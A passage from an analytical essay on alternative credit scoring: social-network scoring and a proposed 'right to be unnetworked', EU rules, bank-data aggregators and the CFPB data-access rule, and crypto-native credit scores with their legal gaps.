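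Wei and colleagues then let people choose their friends with their scores in mind. People become more reluctant to befriend anyone less creditworthy, so they end up with fewer friends who are more like them. Having fewer friends gives the lender less information, but each friend becomes a better guide to the applicant. The lender's average precision is

c + Nc√s / (c + s)

where N is the average number of friends people would have without scoring, and s measures how selective they are, starting at 1. Suppose that N is 10 and that scoring raises s to 2, which halves the variance of the difference in creditworthiness between friends. The average person now has about seven friends. If c is 4, the lender's precision rises from 12 to 13.4, but if c is 1, it falls from 6 to 5.7. Wei and colleagues prove that it falls whenever c is 1 or less. Social credit may therefore defeat itself in places where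 lenders have little else to go on.

A second version of the model has only two kinds of borrower, strong and weak. Weak borrowers avoid one another, because each friendship between them adds to the lender's suspicions. But social pressure can also lead people to improve their finances. In one example with four weak borrowers, two outcomes are stable. Either they form no friendships and make little effort to improve, or they all become friends and make more effort.

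*No credit history?*, a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, reports the team's cautious conclusion that the benefits of better access to credit should outweigh the risks of segregation and discrimination, given appropriate regulation. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz want tighter limits, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the extent of the segregation is unclear.

### The proposed rule

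Having found disclosure and disparate impact law insufficient, they propose a limited "right to be unnetworked". It has two definitions.

Social information means data in any form that come from a social network or the consumer and relate to one of three things:

- the person's past, present or future social ties, whether physical, virtual or interactive
- social activities that digital platforms provide to the person
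- payments for platforms' premium services, such as a LinkedIn Premium account

Derivative social information is data on the same three things about the person's contacts, if it comes from a social network or from the contacts themselves. Social information excludes data from sales and financial transactions that a social network handles as a service provider or intermediary.

The general rule is that creditors may not obtain or use social information to assess creditworthiness. A creditor that receives it without asking does not break the rule, but may use it only under one of five exceptions:

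1. A creditor may consider a financial guaranty that someone gives because of a personal tie to the borrower.
2. It may obtain and use social information to comply with local, state or federal law.
3. It may do so to decide who is eligible for a special credit or assistance programme. The programme must aim to benefit unscored consumers "with exceptional social standing" and follow a written plan that identifies the group and sets out the procedure and criteria.
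4. It may do so as far as necessary to prevent or detect fraud, and may have to show that it needed the information and used it for that purpose.
5. It may use a consumer's social information if the consumer formally asks it to take particular circumstances into account. The creditor must document the request and may not treat the consumer less favourably for making it.

Even under these exceptions, a creditor may never analyse, use or store derivative social information independently of social information.

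This last provision protects contacts less than it seems to. A lender could still use their data alongside the applicant's own, so someone who makes a request under the fifth exception could expose friends who haven't consented. This harm troubled the authors most, and to prevent it the rule would need to require the contacts' consent. The third exception is also broad. People without scores are the main market for social lending, and a lender with a suitable written plan could keep scoring many of them by their contacts.

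### The medical and genetic precedents

A ban could deprive lenders of information that helps them predict default. The authors reply that American law already restricts the use of predictive information for other reasons. Amendments to FCRA in 2003 restricted lenders' use of medical information, although a terminal illness clearly affects someone's chances of repaying. Regulators allow a few narrow exceptions, and the authors modeled their ban on this arrangement. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 similarly restricts health insurers' and employers' use of genetic information, however well it predicts illness.

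These laws show that Congress will sometimes give up accuracy to protect other values, but they do not show that friendships deserve the same treatment. A lender might argue that friendships reveal more about character than genes do, because people choose their friends. But the authors have a good reply. Because people can also choose to end friendships, scoring them by their friends gives them a reason to do so, whereas genetic discrimination cannot change anyone's genes.

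### Does the fifth exception restart unraveling?

The fifth exception protects people who ask a lender to consider their social information. The authors add in a footnote that the exception does not harm people who make no such request, because lenders draw no negative inference about them.

The five borrowers show why this is doubtful. Suppose those at 2% and 4% make requests and get lower rates. The lender follows the rule and infers nothing from the others' silence, but its loans to the other three default at an average of 8%, compared with 6% for the whole group. If it sets its standard rate to cover its losses, that rate rises from 6.4% to 8.7%. The borrower at 6% now has a reason to make a request too, and unraveling begins again.

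A regulator could order the lender to keep the standard rate at 6.4%. To break even, the lender would then have to recover the loss from the two borrowers who made requests, which would eliminate their discount.

The exception would work better if it were limited to applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. These applicants are not yet among its borrowers, so approving them at a rate that covers their own risk does not raise anyone else's rate. The limit would preserve most of the benefit to financial inclusion, since the people it excludes can already get a loan.

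### Lenders' retreat from social data

American lenders were already losing interest when the article appeared. In February 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lenders were dropping plans to use social media as regulators objected. LendUp, which had encouraged applicants to share their accounts, said its experiments had succeeded but it had not used social information in lending decisions because it doubted this was legal. Other lenders doubted that social data were reliable enough to use alone. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz predict continuous growth in their main text and mention all this only in footnotes.

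They reply that many businesses still use social data as a supplement, and that the harms will probably occur even if such data are not the main factor. This is convincing for privacy, because a lender intrudes on an applicant's contacts even if it gives them little weight. It is much less convincing for segregation, because few people would drop a friend to gain a point or two. In the model by Wei and colleagues, people have less reason to be selective about their contacts when they care less about their scores.

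The retreat from social data weakens the case for urgent action more than it weakens the case for a rule. LendUp blamed legal uncertainty rather than poor results, so it or a competitor could return to social data if regulators became more permissive. The retreat was also largely limited to the United States. Lenddo operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, and the large Indian lender whose records showed the predictive value of phone data used measures of social connection.

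### The European rule

The European Union has now adopted its own restriction in its Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. The directive required member states to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal blog. While legislators were considering the directive, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) urged them to specify which kinds of data lenders should and should not process.

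Article 18 requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, according to the European Parliament's summary. The article also states that "Social networks shall not be considered as an external source", according to the text on LawPlayer, a legal website. Article 19(5) also forbids lenders to process personal data from social networks that they find in credit databases.

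Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reads the directive as a ban on using people's social media data to judge their creditworthiness. Article 18 is slightly less explicit, because its sentence about social networks leaves unclear what a lender should do if applicants volunteer their own posts. But a lender would find it hard to argue that a list of friends is information about someone's financial circumstances.

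The directive is stricter than the American proposal in one important respect. Article 18 has no equivalent of the fifth exception, so good borrowers cannot start the unraveling by asking lenders to examine their accounts. But the proposal covers more kinds of data. Its definition of social information includes offline ties and data in any form, so it would cover a phone's call log. European lenders could argue that a call log does not come from a social network, but they would still have to show that it was relevant to the borrower's financial circumstances.

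## Credit scores from bank-account and blockchain records

The European directive steers lenders towards applicants' income and expenses rather than information about their friends. An applicant's bank account usually holds the best record of income and expenses, but the bank has little reason to give a rival lender access to it.

### How lenders get bank data

Fintech lenders often obtain bank records through data aggregators such as Plaid, Finicity and MX, which collect the data and package them for other companies. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Aggregators*, the main method was once screen scraping, in which a customer authorizes a company to log in to the account and extract data. This exposes the whole account, even if the lender needs only a small part of it.

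In *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* (*Utah Law Review*, 2020), Geslevich Packin writes that companies often profit from these data without customers' actual consent, and that aggregators became important without customers noticing. Banks have threatened to block aggregators even when customers agree to share their data, saying that fintech apps collect more data than they need, store it insecurely and sell it. Geslevich Packin suspects that banks also want to protect their competitive advantages, keep their customers and avoid liability for lost data or money.

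Geslevich Packin draws on an Australian law that gives consumers a single right under which all institutions can connect to other data systems. She also suggests regulating aggregators as gatekeepers, much like credit rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds. The rules would need to cover competition as well as consent and security, because credit card companies had recently tried to buy the biggest aggregators. The legal scholars Awrey and Macey likewise complain that supporters of freer data sharing have largely ignored the economics of aggregators.

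### The American rule on data access

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their account data in a usable electronic form. When Geslevich Packin wrote, it was unclear whether the right extended to companies acting with a customer's permission. In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks to share data with such companies free of charge. Banking groups sued, and a federal judge in Kentucky temporarily blocked enforcement while the CFPB reconsidered the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*.

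The CFPB now plans to let banks charge for data access (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026). The Trump administration was reviewing the new proposal in early August 2026 (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). It had not been released by 14 August, when experts predicted that either banks or fintech companies would sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

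Data fees matter most for small loans. If a lender pays $2 to read each applicant's account and approves one applicant in four, it spends $8 on data per loan. That is less than 0.1% of a $10,000 loan but 4% of a $200 loan, and people without credit scores often have to start with small loans.

### Lending to a stranger

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, so no single company can easily rewrite it. Anyone can read a public blockchain without a bank's permission. People keep cryptocurrency in wallets, which appear on the record as strings of letters and digits. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, refers to financial services that run on smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction automatically when its conditions are met.

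Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz (2024), in *Crypto-Native Credit Score*, describe how DeFi lending works. Lenders deposit cryptocurrency in a shared pool and earn interest on it. A borrower locks up a different cryptocurrency as collateral and takes a loan from the pool. The lenders don't know who the borrower is and have no practical way to pursue a defaulter, so they rely on collateral worth more than the loan.

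A borrower might lock up $150 of cryptocurrency to borrow $100, a loan-to-value ratio of 67%. If the smart contract is set to sell the collateral when the ratio reaches 80%, it sells when the collateral's value falls to $125. The contract then repays the $100 loan, takes a $5 penalty and returns $20. The borrower keeps the $100 they borrowed, so they end up with $120 of their original $150. They lost $25 to the fall in price and $5 to the penalty.

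This arrangement suits people who expect their cryptocurrency to rise in value and want cash without selling it. It doesn't help people with no assets, and someone who owned $150 of cryptocurrency and needed $100 for rent could sell some. A Bank for International Settlements bulletin, which Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz quote, concluded that DeFi lending mostly facilitates speculation. A credit score could make this lending more useful, because lenders with good reason to expect repayment might accept $80 of collateral for a $100 loan, or none.

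### From wallet to score

A crypto-native credit score is calculated only from a person's blockchain transactions. The user connects one or more wallets, and the scoring service turns the wallets' history into variables. Spectral, a start-up that built one such score, used past DeFi transactions, forced sales of collateral, the safety margin the borrower kept on loans, the wallet's age and general history, its mix of credit, and market conditions. Machine-learning models combined these into a number, which changed as new transactions arrived. Other services also considered votes on how a protocol (a DeFi service's set of programs) should run, or digital collectibles and gaming transactions.

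These histories are of limited use for training a model to predict whether someone would repay an unsecured loan, because most DeFi borrowers had put up collateral worth more than they owed. A forced sale of the collateral is also a poor substitute for a default, because a sudden fall in prices can trigger a sale even if the borrower is willing to pay.

Some services reward behaviour that has no obvious link to repayment. Telefy, which both scored borrowers and lent to them, promised higher scores to users who held its own coin, so borrowers could raise their scores by buying it.

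### Several wallets

One person can hold any number of wallets. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz point out that borrowers can choose which ones to link, and that a defaulter can switch to a new wallet and apply again.

Borrowers can abandon one wallet and build a good record in another, which limits how much collateral a score can replace. A borrower who puts up $80 for a $100 loan and disappears gains $20 but loses the wallet's good record. If building an equally good record in another wallet would cost $15, the borrower comes out $5 ahead. The cost may be low, since a user can repeatedly borrow against ample collateral and repay the next day. Unless lenders trust borrowers to be honest, they can safely waive only as much collateral as the record would cost to replace.

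Honest newcomers also suffer, because lenders can't tell their empty wallets from those of defaulters starting again. This puts them in much the same position as people with thin credit files at a bank. Of 100 new wallets, 60 might belong to newcomers with a 5% default risk and 40 to past defaulters with a 50% risk, for an average risk of 23%. A lender that loses the whole loan in a default would have to charge about 30% interest to break even, compared with 5.3% if it could identify the newcomers. Checking borrowers' identities would solve this, but DeFi's supporters regard pseudonymity as one of its main attractions.

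### Scores that mix both kinds of data

Other services add conventional data to blockchain records. In *Decentralized Credit Scoring: Black Box 3.0* (2024), Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz examine these hybrid scores, which can draw on anything from credit reports to social media and which providers promote as fairer. They find that the scores have the same distortions as other algorithmic scores, and that smart contracts and oracles, the external algorithms that feed data into them, cause new problems and increase the risk of error and bias. They want regulators to protect consumers better by strengthening the points where DeFi connects with traditional finance.

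Lenders do not appear to have adopted either kind of score widely. Prestare, a lender with its own crypto-native score, had closed by the time the *Cardozo Law Review* published *Crypto-Native Credit Score* in 2024. Bluwhale, a technology platform, has a more recent hybrid score that uses crypto wallets, exchanges and bank accounts. But financial institutions were not offering it, according to EMARKETER's *FIs that update their determinants of creditworthiness could get an edge*, and part of its appeal was that young people like to compare their statistics with their friends'.

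### Inclusion or predatory lending?

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz take their definition of predatory lending from the legal scholars Engel and McCoy. It covers onerous practices, often aimed at vulnerable people, that lead to devastating losses such as bankruptcy. The signs include deception, a lack of transparency, loans that cause severe harm, and terms that make borrowers waive legal rights.

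They argue that crypto-native scoring may fit this definition. People without a blockchain history can't get a loan with reduced collateral, so they must first build a history by taking fully secured loans, which requires buying volatile assets. The authors expect the harm to fall most heavily on minorities, whom promoters had courted through social media and celebrity endorsements. They cite a 2022 survey in which 25% of Black Americans said they owned cryptocurrency, compared with 15% of white investors. In the same survey, 30% of Black investors believed that cryptocurrency was regulated, compared with 14% of white investors.

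The mechanism is plausible. In the example above, someone who bought the $150 of cryptocurrency only to build a score would have paid $30 and ended up with a forced sale on their record. A secured credit card also requires a deposit to build a credit history, but the deposit is in dollars and does not lose a sixth of its value when a market falls.

There is much less evidence that this has happened. The survey shows who owned cryptocurrency, but the authors give no figures for how many people borrowed against it or did so to improve a score. Their main examples of ruined customers come from FTX, Celsius and other centralized companies that held people's money and went bankrupt, and their account of those failures does not involve crypto-native scores.

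Financial inclusion is hardest to tell apart from predatory lending when a credit score gets someone approved for a loan they will probably default on. If a borrower has a 60% chance of default, approving the loan counts towards financial inclusion, but the borrower will probably end up with a debt they can't pay. The loan is predatory if the lender hides the risk or sets terms under which a default would ruin the borrower. The risk alone doesn't make it predatory, because someone might knowingly accept that risk to pay for a training course that offers a small chance of a much better job.

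An unsecured lender charging ordinary rates would lose money on this borrower, so it has a reason to refuse the loan. A lender holding $150 in collateral against a $100 loan usually gets its money back even if the borrower defaults, so it has little reason to ask whether the borrower can repay. An accurate score that replaced collateral could therefore make lenders more careful, unless they can charge enough to profit from a group in which most people default.

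### Open records, closed scores

A public ledger lets applicants check the transactions behind their scores, which most bank customers can't do, but it doesn't show how the service weighs those transactions. Telefy said little about its model except that it considered a wallet's contents and transactions. Outside researchers can study the same records without a company's permission, but they would struggle to test for discrimination because a wallet has no surname or home address from which to estimate race.

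Once somebody connects a wallet to a borrower's name, anyone can read the wallet's whole history, and a borrower who links several wallets to improve a score may reveal that they belong to the same person. The record also shows the other party to each payment, so derivative privacy harm can occur here too. FCRA generally stops credit bureaus from reporting unpaid debts after seven years. A scoring service could ignore old defaults too, but it could not remove them from the blockchain or stop other lenders from using them.

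### Who has to obey the law?

American credit statutes place duties on people and organizations, and a smart contract is neither. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz go through four of them.

| Statute | Who has duties under it | Does it cover DeFi, in the authors' view? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending Act (disclosure of loan costs) | People and organizations that regularly lend to consumers | Unclear |
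| FCRA | Those who regularly compile or evaluate consumer information for others | Probably, for services that sell scores; perhaps not for protocols that score only their own borrowers |
| ECOA | Those who regularly grant or arrange credit, or take part in the decision as assignees | Unclear for protocols that run entirely on a blockchain |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (privacy and data security) | Businesses significantly engaged in financial activities | Possibly |

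They also ask whether FCRA applies at all, because it protects individuals and these services score wallets. This doubt seems overstated, since a report on a wallet is about its owner, just as a report on a bank account is. The objection is stronger if the wallet belongs to a company or a bot.

The harder problem is finding someone to hold responsible. Regulators can order a company that sells scores to correct an error, because it has staff and an address. With a lending protocol, the people who might be held responsible include its developers and those who vote on its rules. In a case against Ooki DAO, a collective that ran a trading protocol, the federal commodities regulator argued that everyone who voted was potentially liable for its violations. Under ECOA, the same approach could make a person with a few voting tokens liable for a refusal they knew nothing about. Liability would be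 fairer if it depended on control, and the authors note that individuals still run many supposedly decentralized projects.

### The proposed rules

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz want the CFPB to oversee lending protocols. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the bureau prohibit unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and they argue that lending protocols fall within the catch-all for other entities at the end of the act's definition of a "person". This definition is a better legal basis than ECOA's narrower one, but a regulator still needs somebody who can change the program or pay compensation.

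Their other proposal would require "finfluencers", people who promote financial products on social media, to tell regulators before any promotion what they own, who is paying them and what conflicts of interest they have. They would also have to disclose their wallet addresses, education and any criminal record. Those who broke the rules would forfeit their proceeds to a fund for consumers who had lost money. This proposal would be easier to enforce, since promoters are identifiable and usually want to be noticed. It would reduce the number of people drawn into risky loans but would not make the scores more accurate.

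Both proposals depend on an active CFPB. The bureau has recently retreated from regulating credit discrimination, so it is unlikely to extend its oversight to blockchain lenders soon.
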